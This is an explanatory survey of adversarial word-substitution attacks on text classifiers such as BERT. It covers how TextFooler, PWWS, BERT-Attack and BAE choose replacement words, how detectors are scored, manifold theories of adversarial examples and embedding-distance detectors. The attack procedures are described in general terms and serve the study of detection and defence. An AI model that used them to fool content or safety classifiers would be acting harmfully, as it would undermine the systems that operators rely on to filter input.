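# Detecting adversarial text examples, and checking them by human relabelling

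## Adversarial text examples and what it means to detect them

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a fixed set of classes, such as film reviews into positive or negative, online comments into toxic or harmless, or news items by topic. An adversarial text example is a text that someone has edited, usually by swapping a few words, so that the classifier assigns it a different class, on the assumption that the correct class has not changed. A detector is a separate procedure that flags adversarial examples among incoming texts.

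Detectors miss some of these texts. One possible explanation is that the edit changed the text's meaning, so the classifier's new label is correct and the text is now an ordinary member of another class, with nothing abnormal to detect. Researchers can check this by human relabelling, in which people who have not seen the original label classify the edited text. How much this check can settle depends on what counts as an adversarial example and how researchers score a detector.

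Detection also has uses besides making classifiers harder to mislead. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) give the example of software that analyses reviews to learn what consumers think. A review planted by an adversary doesn't provide that information, whichever label it receives, so the operator may prefer to discard it.

### The definition and its gap

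Let f be a classifier and s a text that f classifies correctly. In the notation of Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, an edited text s′ is an adversarial example when

f(s′) ≠ f(s) and sim(s, s′) ≥ t.

Here sim is a score of how similar the two texts are, and t is a threshold that the attack's designer chooses. The score usually comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words or texts. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow. Two arrows that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and the value falls as the angle between them grows.

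Neither condition involves the correct label of s′. Yoo and colleagues come closer by defining an oracle F* that always returns the correct class and requiring that F*(s) = f(s) ≠ f(s′). But they apply the oracle only to the original text, whose correct label is already in the dataset. For the edited text, they too use similarity constraints, because a program that could verify F*(s′) = F*(s) for any edit would itself be a perfect classifier, making f unnecessary. Using a similarity constraint in place of the correct label assumes that a high score means the same meaning, and that texts with the same meaning have the same label.

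*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of about 1.5 million successful attacks, gives an example in which the classifier's prediction changes but is still correct. The classifier marked the original sentence, "the acting is amateurish", as negative with 63.7% confidence. Two attacks misspelled the last word, as "amateirish" and "aateurish", and the classifier switched to positive. It was wrong both times, because a reader can still recognise the word. Another attack, IGA, replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly switched to positive. Asthana and colleagues note that the true label changed along with the sentiment. All three edits still satisfy f(s′) ≠ f(s) and count as successful attacks.

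*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) illustrates its detection method with a sentence about a film in which "terrible" replaces "awful". The review remains as negative as it was, so this is the kind of edit the definition is meant to describe, but the definition also allows the swap to "enthusiastic".

There is reason to expect an attack to produce some texts that really do belong to the new class. The attack searches for the words that push f hardest towards another class, and if f is any good, the words that push it towards "positive" include many that really are positive. The search cannot distinguish a classifier error from a genuine change of content, so only the similarity constraints limit such changes.

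### Four word-substitution attacks

Most detector experiments use word-substitution attacks, automatic methods that make adversarial examples by replacing words. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a detector paper, gives the usual reasons: a spell-checker can filter out most typing-error attacks, and attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and preserve the meaning poorly. The word-substitution attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE recur throughout the literature.

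These attacks follow the same basic procedure. The program estimates how much each word matters by deleting or hiding it and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class drops. Starting with the most influential word, it collects candidate replacements, discards those that fail its constraints and tries the rest. If a candidate flips the prediction, the attack ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the swap that lowers confidence in the correct class most and moves to the next word. PWWS uses a slightly different order, choosing the most damaging synonym for every word before it ranks the words.

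The attacks differ in where the candidates come from. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours among "counter-fitted" embeddings, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It then keeps a candidate only if it is similar enough to the original word, has a matching part of speech, and produces a sentence similar enough to the original. Sentence similarity is measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one embedding.

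*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It also replaces names of people, places and organisations with others of the same type, choosing the name that occurs most often in texts of the other classes. It sets no similarity threshold.

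BERT-Attack and BAE both use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the original word in place while BERT generates alternatives, hoping that these will stay close to it. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hide the word first, so BERT has only the context to work from. They warn that BERT may then replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". Li and colleagues filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks for the same reason, but concede that some can still get through.

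These attacks do not always use their published thresholds. Researchers mostly run them through TextAttack, an open-source library whose code comments record several discrepancies. Jin and colleagues state a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, but their released code behaves as if it were 0.5. The same code omits a division by π when it compares sentences, so a nominal threshold of 0.5 becomes a much stricter 0.841 on the angular scale. BAE's code inherited this error, so TextAttack raises BAE's stated threshold of 0.8 to 0.936.

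| Attack | Source of candidates | Checks on the word | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted embeddings | Cosine of 0.5; part of speech | 0.841 angular (0.878 cosine), in a 15-word window |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | None | None |
| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT proposals, word left visible | Antonym filter for sentiment, in the original paper | 0.2 cosine, over the whole text |
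| BAE | 50 BERT proposals, word hidden | Part of speech | 0.936 cosine, in a 15-word window |

These settings explain much of the difference in how often each attack succeeds. When Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks against the same BERT news-topic classifier, TextFooler succeeded on 85% of texts, BERT-Attack on 79%, PWWS on 65% and BAE on 14%. BAE and BERT-Attack use the same kind of model, so the gap between them comes mostly from the sentence threshold.

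Even a strict sentence-similarity threshold protects the label poorly. In TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and BAE, the sentence check does not apply to texts shorter than its 15-word window. "The food was good" has four words. If BERT proposes replacing "good" with "bad", the swap passes the part-of-speech check, and BAE has no other check to stop it. TextFooler would still apply its word-similarity check. Texts under 15 words are common in the data. Yoo and colleagues give a median length of 16 words for SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. TextAttack's code for BERT-Attack lists no antonym filter, and it quotes one of the attack's designers calling the sentence score "not a golden metric".

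Synonym lists have a different weakness, which is that they often supply a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sorted 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news texts and found that only 20.2% matched the sense the original word had in its sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". They also found few synonyms among the candidates that other methods use. On average, about 1.2 of 30 counter-fitted neighbours were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any sense, and BERT's proposals included fewer than one.

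Those figures depend on software that guesses word senses, and they count a good replacement as a failure if WordNet doesn't list it. More importantly, a replacement can have the wrong sense without changing the text's correct label. For example, "I highly urge it" is poor English, but few readers would take it for a bad review.

### Label, meaning and naturalness

What an edit preserves can therefore mean several things. An edit is label-preserving if readers still give the text its original class. It is meaning-preserving if the text still says the same thing, which is normally a stricter demand; Asthana and colleagues call label preservation "a narrow aspect of total semantic preservation". Naturalness is the degree to which readers take the text to be written by a person and unaltered. Jin and colleagues listed versions of all three as separate requirements for a good attack, and Dyrmishi,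 Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured each with its own survey questions. (Their word for label preservation is "validity".)

A text can easily keep one of the three and lose another. Swapping one city for another in a report on a foreign election makes the report false, but it is still world news. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler replaced "great" with "gargantuan" in "Great character interaction". The review is still favourable, but no reviewer would write it. "The food was bad" is natural but no longer has its original label.

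Morris and colleagues construct a case in which a change of wording alters the correct label but not the meaning. When the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" moves the text into the other class. This rarely happens in sentiment and topic tasks, but it shows that the correct label depends on the task as well as on the meaning.

The distinction matters for detection because a detector may react to an odd word, which affects a text's naturalness. One explanation for an undetected example is that it is an ordinary text of another class, but this holds only if the label has changed and the text reads normally. Evidence that an edit damaged the meaning does not establish either condition.

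Morris and colleagues also built a stricter version of TextFooler, now usually called TF-adj, with a grammar checker and similarity thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They set these thresholds at the point where people they surveyed began to agree that the meaning was preserved. Detector papers, such as *RTD-Guard*, often include TF-adj alongside the looser attacks.

### How to score a detector

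A detector classifies a text as adversarial or not, without access to the original for comparison. Most detectors compute a score for how suspicious the text looks and flag any text whose score is beyond a cut-off.

To test a detector, researchers mix ordinary texts with successful attacks. Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The ordinary and attacked texts can come from separate parts of a dataset, which lets the experimenter choose the proportions. Or both can come from the same part, in which case the test set contains many edited texts along with their originals, and the attack's success rate determines the proportions. Either way, a text counts as adversarial because it changed the classifier's prediction and met the attack's constraints, and no person rereads it.

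The standard measures then follow from counting.

- The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R).
- AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the cut-off moves. It equals the chance that a random adversarial text looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

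Yoo and colleagues report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, but the definition they give in words describes precision.

F1 makes weak detectors look better than they are. If half the texts in a test set are adversarial, a procedure that flags every text without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A detector with a false positive rate of 10% must catch 55% of the adversarial texts to match that. An F1 of 0.7 on balanced data is therefore hardly better than flagging everything, whereas an AUC of 0.7 shows some ability to tell the two groups apart.

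Precision depends just as heavily on the mixture of adversarial and ordinary texts. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial texts and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones has a precision of 90% on a balanced test set. If only 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, the same detector flags 90 of those and 990 ordinary ones, so its precision is about 8%.

### Which misses are failures

All of these measures count every successful attack as one the detector should catch. When the correct label of the edited text is in doubt, the cases divide as follows.

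| | Detector flags the text | Detector misses the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** | The classifier is wrong and the detector gives warning | The classifier is wrong and there is no warning |
| **Label changed** | The classifier is right; the detector has found an edit, or merely raised an alarm | The classifier is right; there may be nothing abnormal to find |

Only the top right cell is plainly a detector failure. How to judge the bottom row depends on what the detector is for. An operator who wants to discard planted reviews benefits from catching "the acting is enthusiastic", whether or not its label is true, and is worse off if the detector misses it. An operator who only wants to know when the classifier is wrong has no use for the flag. Benchmarks score both rows the same way.

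Asthana and colleagues had people relabel a sample of their attacks and counted the original label as lost in about a third of them. But finding changed labels among a detector's misses does not by itself explain the misses. Imagine 100 edited texts, 30 of them with a changed label. If a detector flags 63 of the 70 label-preserving texts and 15 of the 30 label-changing ones, its reported detection rate is 78%, but its rate on the label-preserving texts is 90%, so label change accounts for much of the shortfall. If instead it flags 80% of both groups, 30% of its misses still have a changed label, yet removing all the label-changing texts leaves the detection rate at 80%. Testing whether label change explains the misses therefore requires comparing how often labels changed among the misses and among the catches. Theories about data manifolds, the regions of embedding space near which natural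 texts are supposed to lie, give a reason to expect a difference, but experiments are needed to show whether there is one.

People who relabel a text can also decide that it fits no class, an answer the table doesn't include. Morris and colleagues show a review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". One reader might call the result negative, while another might reasonably say that it isn't a review of anything.

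Survey designs tend to hide the answer that a text is neutral or empty. Dyrmishi and colleagues made participants choose between positive and negative, though they asked separately how clear the meaning was. Asthana and colleagues used a five-point scale and, in two-class tasks, counted a median rating of exactly 3 as a lost label, so texts that people found neutral or empty were counted with texts that had clearly changed class. The difference matters for detection. A detector may pass "The acting is enthusiastic" because it is a normal positive sentence, but it should flag the sappy motorbike example, which is not a normal sentence of any class.

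## What data manifolds imply about detection

The claim that a detector has nothing to find in "The acting is enthusiastic" rests on a geometric picture of where ordinary data lie. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close enough, such as a curve or the surface of a ball. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) states the usual manifold hypothesis, which is that real-world data with many coordinates often lie on or near a manifold with fewer dimensions. The manifold's number of dimensions is the data's intrinsic dimension. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates. Almost every setting of them looks like static, and the settings that show a handwritten digit form a thin region in the space of possible images.

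Suppose, for example, that every natural data point lies on the horizontal axis of a plane, at (x, 0), and that its correct class is the sign of x. A classifier that answers "positive" when x + 100y exceeds 0 makes no mistakes on these data, because y is always 0. Suppose someone now edits the negative point (−1, 0).

- **A step off the line.** At (−1, 0.011) the classifier computes −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 and switches to positive, after a move of only 0.011.
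- **A step across the true border.** At (0.1, 0) the classifier also switches to positive, but the move is a hundred times longer and the new point really is positive.
- **A step into an error on the line.** If training had put the classifier's border slightly wrong, at x = −0.2, a move to (−0.1, 0) would change the answer although the point is still on the line and still negative.

A detector that measures distance from the line catches the step off it and misses the other two.

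### The off-manifold conjecture

According to the off-manifold conjecture, adversarial examples fool models by leaving the region where natural data lie. The conjecture goes back to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which argued against the earlier explanation that inputs with many coordinates are vulnerable because many tiny changes add up. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and found that the vulnerability got no worse.

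Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that training fixes a classifier's boundary only where there are data. Beyond the data, the boundary can tilt until it runs close alongside them, as it does in the line example because of the factor of 100. This tilting barely reduces the classifier's accuracy. Tanay and Griffin work out a case where the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Turning a straight boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the direction with less variation then changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data.

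The same work contains an early example of a perturbation that changes an image's true label. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images, both with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. When they pushed an image from the black class across the boundary of a linear classifier, its right half turned white, making it a genuine member of the other class. They concluded that this classification problem has no adversarial examples.

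Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the conjecture on images with a known manifold, which they built by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial image, they looked for the nearest image that the same process could produce with the same font and letter. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same pattern with handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

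*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) refines the conjecture more than it competes with it. It proposes that during training the decision boundary first moves very close to the manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side, so an attack only has to push an image through its dimple.

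To check this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and split each adversarial change into a part along the manifold and a part off it. The part off the manifold looked like noise and was almost enough on its own to change the classifier's answer. The part along the manifold was small and had little effect, but a person could interpret it. In one case, it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2. When they forced the attack to stay on the manifold, it had to change the image much more, and the changes resembled the target class.

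Word substitution cannot take a tiny step off the data manifold, as image attacks can, because its smallest edit replaces a whole word, which a reader will see. Image attacks usually keep the correct label because their changes are too small to notice, so their success is weak evidence that word substitutions also keep it.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, constructed a case that the off-manifold conjecture does not cover. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point was on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked the network by moving points only along their own sphere, so each point remained natural data of the same class.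 The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that in many dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers even a small share of it. If a model errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

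Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. With μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10, however the model works.

Real data do not lie on spheres. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites later proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable when data are spread out enough, and another that they are avoidable when each class is concentrated enough. One of the inevitability proofs covers even perfect classifiers. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on natural data, so if it assigns a different class to a nearby natural point, that class must be correct.

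Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, mistakes on new data that an attack has found. They produced such examples by altering the short code that a generator turns into an image. As they added training images, the classifier's test error and the success rate of this attack fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Their definition requires that the classifier be wrong about the edited input and that the original class still be the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. The usual definition for text omits the second condition. They do not count an edit that makes another class more probable as adversarial, because it has changed the label.

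Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of the damage comes from examples on the manifold. They attacked classifiers by changing pixels directly and by changing a generator's latent code. The second method should keep the image approximately on the manifold. Some of the classifiers had been adversarially trained, meaning that their training data included adversarial examples with their original labels.

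| Images | Training | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

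Adversarial training against pixel attacks gave little protection against the generator attack. Xiao and colleagues also say that on-manifold examples are the more effective kind against classifiers with standard training, but in these results this holds only for CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the generator attack has no limit on how much it can change the pixels.

A second experiment gave both kinds of attack the same pixel limit. Xiao and colleagues confined one attack to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training fell to 12% and 22% respectively, so the directions closer to the manifold did more harm. (For the adversarially trained model, using 1,000 directions, they report 58.74% and 66.43%, but their sentence assigns the lower figure to the directions of least variation.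 That contradicts their conclusion, so the two have probably changed places.)

In the generator experiments, both teams relied on the generator to preserve the label, assuming that one trained to draw a single class would draw only that class. Stutz and colleagues concede that theirs sometimes drew examples off the true manifold, such as a misshapen "A". Word-substitution attacks lack even this safeguard.

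### A limit on any detector

Probability theory sets a limit on detection that needs no manifold. Let P be the distribution of clean texts, meaning ordinary unedited ones, and Q the distribution of adversarial texts. A detector flags some set A of all possible texts. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that any set of texts can show:

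TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The detector's own set is one of these, so

Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this inequality to bound a test's true positive rate by its false positive rate plus the total variation. The limit is attainable in principle, because the smallest possible sum of a test's two error rates is exactly 1 − TV(P, Q), as *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) notes.

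Now suppose that a share m of the adversarial texts is distributed exactly like clean text, and that the rest follow some other distribution R. Then Q = mP + (1 − m)R. A detector with false positive rate a flags the clean-like texts at that same rate, because nothing distinguishes them from clean ones. At best it flags all the others. Its detection rate is therefore

Q(A) = m·a + (1 − m)·R(A) ≤ 1 − m + m·a.

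With m = 0.3 and a = 0.05, the limit is 0.7 + 0.015 = 0.715, so no detector can catch more than 71.5% of these adversarial texts at a false positive rate of 5%. A clean-like adversarial text looks more suspicious than a random clean text half the time, so AUC is also limited to at most 1 − m/2, or 0.85 here.

By the same formula, if a detector catches a share d of adversarial texts, m is at most (1 − d)/(1 − a). For example, if it catches 90% with a false positive rate of 5%, at most 10.5% of the adversarial texts were distributed like clean text. A low detection rate doesn't show that m is high, because the detector may be poor.

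An edit that moves a text from one class's region into another's is the natural candidate for the clean-like share. "The acting is enthusiastic" is a sentence that a reviewer might write. A detector that sees only the text must treat the reviewer's sentence and the attacker's identical one alike, so it can flag the attack only by flagging the honest review as well. (A detector that also sees the original, or the long series of near-identical queries that an attack sends, has more to go on, and the limit does not apply to it.)

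Texts that an attack moves into the positive class resemble clean positive texts, not clean texts in general. A detector could use this by raising all its false alarms on positive texts. If half the clean texts are positive, an overall false positive rate of 5% lets the detector flag 10% of the clean positive texts, and the limit rises from 0.715 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73.

### Changed labels and clean-like texts

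Relabelling can give an upper bound on m, the share of adversarial texts that are clean-like. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of clean texts correctly. It must also label 95% of the clean-like adversarial texts correctly, since they have the same distribution. But all of these texts changed the classifier's answer, so wherever the new answer is right, the correct label must have changed. At least 95% of the clean-like texts therefore changed label. If people find that 30% of all the adversarial texts changed label, m is at most 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32.

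*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used related reasoning to conclude that adversarial examples must be distributed differently from legitimate ones, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. That conclusion fails for label-changing examples, which the classifier does label correctly.

However, a text whose label has changed does not necessarily resemble clean text. Word-substitution attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, so the resulting texts may be closer to the classifier's boundary than most ordinary texts of the new class. The replacement words may also be rare or fit badly with the words around them. Reviews that people rewrite by hand to reverse the verdict are more likely to resemble ordinary reviews.

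A text's position relative to the manifold and its correct label are separate properties, and all four combinations can occur. The table uses whether a text reads naturally as a rough guide to whether it lies near the manifold.

| | Probably near natural text | Probably away from natural text |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** | "terrible" in place of "awful" | "Gargantuan character interaction" |
| **Label changed** | "The food was bad", from "The food was good" | The "surprisingly sappy motorbike" review, for a reader who takes it as negative |

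The natural, label-preserving texts in the top left cell correspond to the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres. They lie on the manifold, so a detector that measures distance from it will miss them. Yet as a group they are not distributed like clean text, because they all fall in the small region where the classifier is wrong. A detector with access to the correct label of every text could flag exactly that region. The total variation limit therefore accounts for a detector's failure to catch label-changing texts that look ordinary, but not for its failure to catch these. Catching them may still be as hard as building a better classifier.

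### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a version of that last claim. It treats the detector and classifier as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects each altered input within ε of x or gives it the same label. Tramèr converts such a system into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to distance ε/2.

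Suppose an attacker has moved x to a point z within ε/2. The new classifier works as follows.

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector returns a class, the classifier gives that class.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and gives that input's class.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so that input is within ε of x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts in that range, so the new classifier labels z correctly. The same reasoning shows why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

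The search is usually far too slow to run on images, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. He examined 14 image detectors and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For instance, one detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that size. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them.

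For text, the theorem's most doubtful premise is that every input within ε of x has x's correct label. Suppose distance is the number of replaced words, and that "The food was good" and "The food was bad" both occur in the data. The system must classify the second sentence as negative when a customer writes it. But when an attacker makes it from the first sentence, the definition requires the system to reject it or answer "positive". The system can't do both, so although the theorem remains true, no system can be robust on both sentences, even for one-word edits.

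Tramèr found a similar problem with images. One of the 14 detectors was claimed to handle changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class. An attacker who can make changes that large can turn one digit into another.

The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The number of replaced words and the angle between two embeddings both obey it, but the common measure "1 minus cosine similarity" does not. Two steps that each keep a cosine of 0.9 can end at a cosine of 0.62 from the start, so two steps of distance 0.1 can cover a distance of 0.38. If distance is measured as an angle, the theorem applies, and robust detection down to a cosine of 0.62 would imply robust classification down to 0.9. The rules of actual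 attacks fit the theorem less well. TextFooler, for example, draws candidates from lists of nearest neighbours, and one word can be on another's list without the reverse being true.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. That proof needs a point halfway between the original and the altered input, and no such text exists when the two differ by one word. The original direction, from detector to classifier, also gives no useful guarantee for one-word edits, because the only text within half a word of a given text is the text itself.

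The reduction matters more for longer edits, provided the label stays the same. A detector that stopped every label-preserving edit of up to ten words would imply that a classifier robust to edits of up to five words exists. The search is finite but can be very large. With 50 candidates for each word of a 16-word sentence, there are 300,000 ways to replace two words, which a computer could check, but about 1.4 trillion ways to replace five. The theorem also requires the detector to handle every permitted edit, whereas a detection rate against TextFooler is measured only on the edits TextFooler produces.

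### What a manifold could mean for text

Images have a natural space, because a small change to a pixel value gives another image, whereas texts are strings of separate symbols, with nothing between "good" and "bad". To test the off-manifold conjecture on text, Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, therefore define the manifold in the embedding space of a language model. They assume that the manifold consists of several disconnected pieces, citing evidence that embeddings form separate clusters.

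Whether a text lies on the manifold depends on the model that produces the embeddings. An edited sentence may lie near ordinary sentences in one model's embedding space and far from them in another's. Converting a text into an embedding can discard information but cannot add any, so the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and adversarial embeddings is at most the distance between the distributions of the texts themselves. If a detector that uses one embedding misses an example, another detector may still catch it.

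Some evidence suggests that text embeddings have a low intrinsic dimension. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found that well-formed texts have an intrinsic dimension of about 5 to 15, although their embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The figure was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic writing and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. Text sources ranked in almost the same order whichever model produced the embeddings.

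These figures are of limited use for detection. Pedashenko and colleagues measured the cloud of points formed by the tokens (words or pieces of words) within a single text, but detection depends on the region that contains whole texts, each represented by one point. They also excluded texts of fewer than 150 tokens, for which the estimates are unstable, and most sentences in SST-2 are much shorter. Their measure changed little when they destroyed a text's meaning but kept its pattern of repeated words, so it may not respond to a few bad substitutions.

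The choice of points can even change whether shuffling text raises or lowers its intrinsic dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens in 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens each and found that the intrinsic dimension within a passage rose. They note that earlier work found the dimension fell when each passage was represented by its last token and the whole collection was measured. Detectors therefore cannot safely rely on damaged text always spreading into extra dimensions.

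A more basic objection is that the points may not form a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this on the input embeddings of four language models in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025). On a smooth manifold of dimension k, the number of points within a small radius r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power k, so a log-log plot of that number against r is a straight line with slope k. Robinson and colleagues drew this plot for every token and rejected the manifold hypothesis wherever the slope changed by more than chance would explain.

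They rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B, out of vocabularies of 32,016 to 50,257 tokens. These shares are small, but a manifold must be regular everywhere, so a single genuine break rules one out. The estimated dimension also varied greatly between tokens. At small radii in Mistral 7B, it ranged from 9 to 220 for the middle half of the tokens. Mistral and Llemma have identical vocabularies but different irregularities, which suggests that both training and language shape the geometry.

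Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It relies on an estimate of the manifold's curvature, so a rejection may reflect a sharp curve instead of a true break. It also examines the embeddings of single tokens, before the model combines them into a representation of a text. They prove that longer inputs do not reliably remove the irregularities, and that under certain conditions these carry through to a model's output. But they did not test the whole-text embeddings that a detector for a BERT classifier would use.

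A distance-based detector requires only that ordinary texts lie close together in one model's embedding space and that edited texts lie farther out often enough to be detected. This is a much weaker assumption than a smooth manifold, but it still has to be tested experimentally.

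## Experiments with detectors that measure distance in embedding space

To test whether edited texts lie farther from ordinary ones, Nguyen and Luu modelled the region that ordinary texts occupy in the embedding space of each of three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). They used an InfoGAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake embeddings, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from embeddings of real texts. The set of embeddings that the trained generator can produce serves as an approximate manifold.

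A standard generator cannot reproduce a manifold made of several disconnected pieces. Its random inputs come from a connected space, and a continuous function maps a connected space to a connected set, so the generator also produces points in the gaps between clusters. Nguyen and Luu therefore added a second input, a code c with a fixed number of possible values, each meant to select a separate piece. Another network, Q, learns to recover the code from an embedding, which pushes the generator to make the pieces distinguishable.

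The distance of a text with embedding t then takes three steps to compute.

1. Q chooses the piece to which t most probably belongs.
2. The generator produces a batch of random embeddings from that piece.
3. The nearest of them becomes the projection t̂, and the distance is ‖t − t̂‖, the length of the gap between the two.

Because the batch is only a sample, this distance can overstate how far t lies from the piece, but never understate it.

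Nguyen and Luu applied the measure to test reviews from IMDB, a large set of film reviews that average 314 words. They compared each original with a version edited by BERT-Attack and with a version that had random words replaced by synonyms at the same average rate as in the attack. In all three language models, the adversarial reviews were clearly farther from the manifold than the originals. The randomly edited reviews were nearly the same distance from it as the originals, so replacing words does not by itself move a text away from the manifold. Nguyen and Luu present these results as histograms and give no detection rate or false positive rate.

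They also used the projection as a defence, by having the classifier label t̂ instead of t. Under BERT-Attack, this raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 1.0% to 33.7%, and RoBERTa's from 0.1% to 51.6%. A generator without separate pieces reached only 4.3% and 2.9%, which supports the idea that text embeddings form clusters. These accuracies assume that every edited review keeps its original label. If an attack turned a negative review into a positive one, the answer "negative" would still count as correct.

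### Two gaps in the distance test

Nobody relabelled the edited reviews, so the histograms cannot show whether those that stayed close to the manifold had changed class. But the edited reviews were generally not as close to the manifold as the originals, which is evidence that BERT-Attack did not mostly turn reviews into ordinary reviews of the other class. Ordinary reviews of the other class should have been about as close as the originals.

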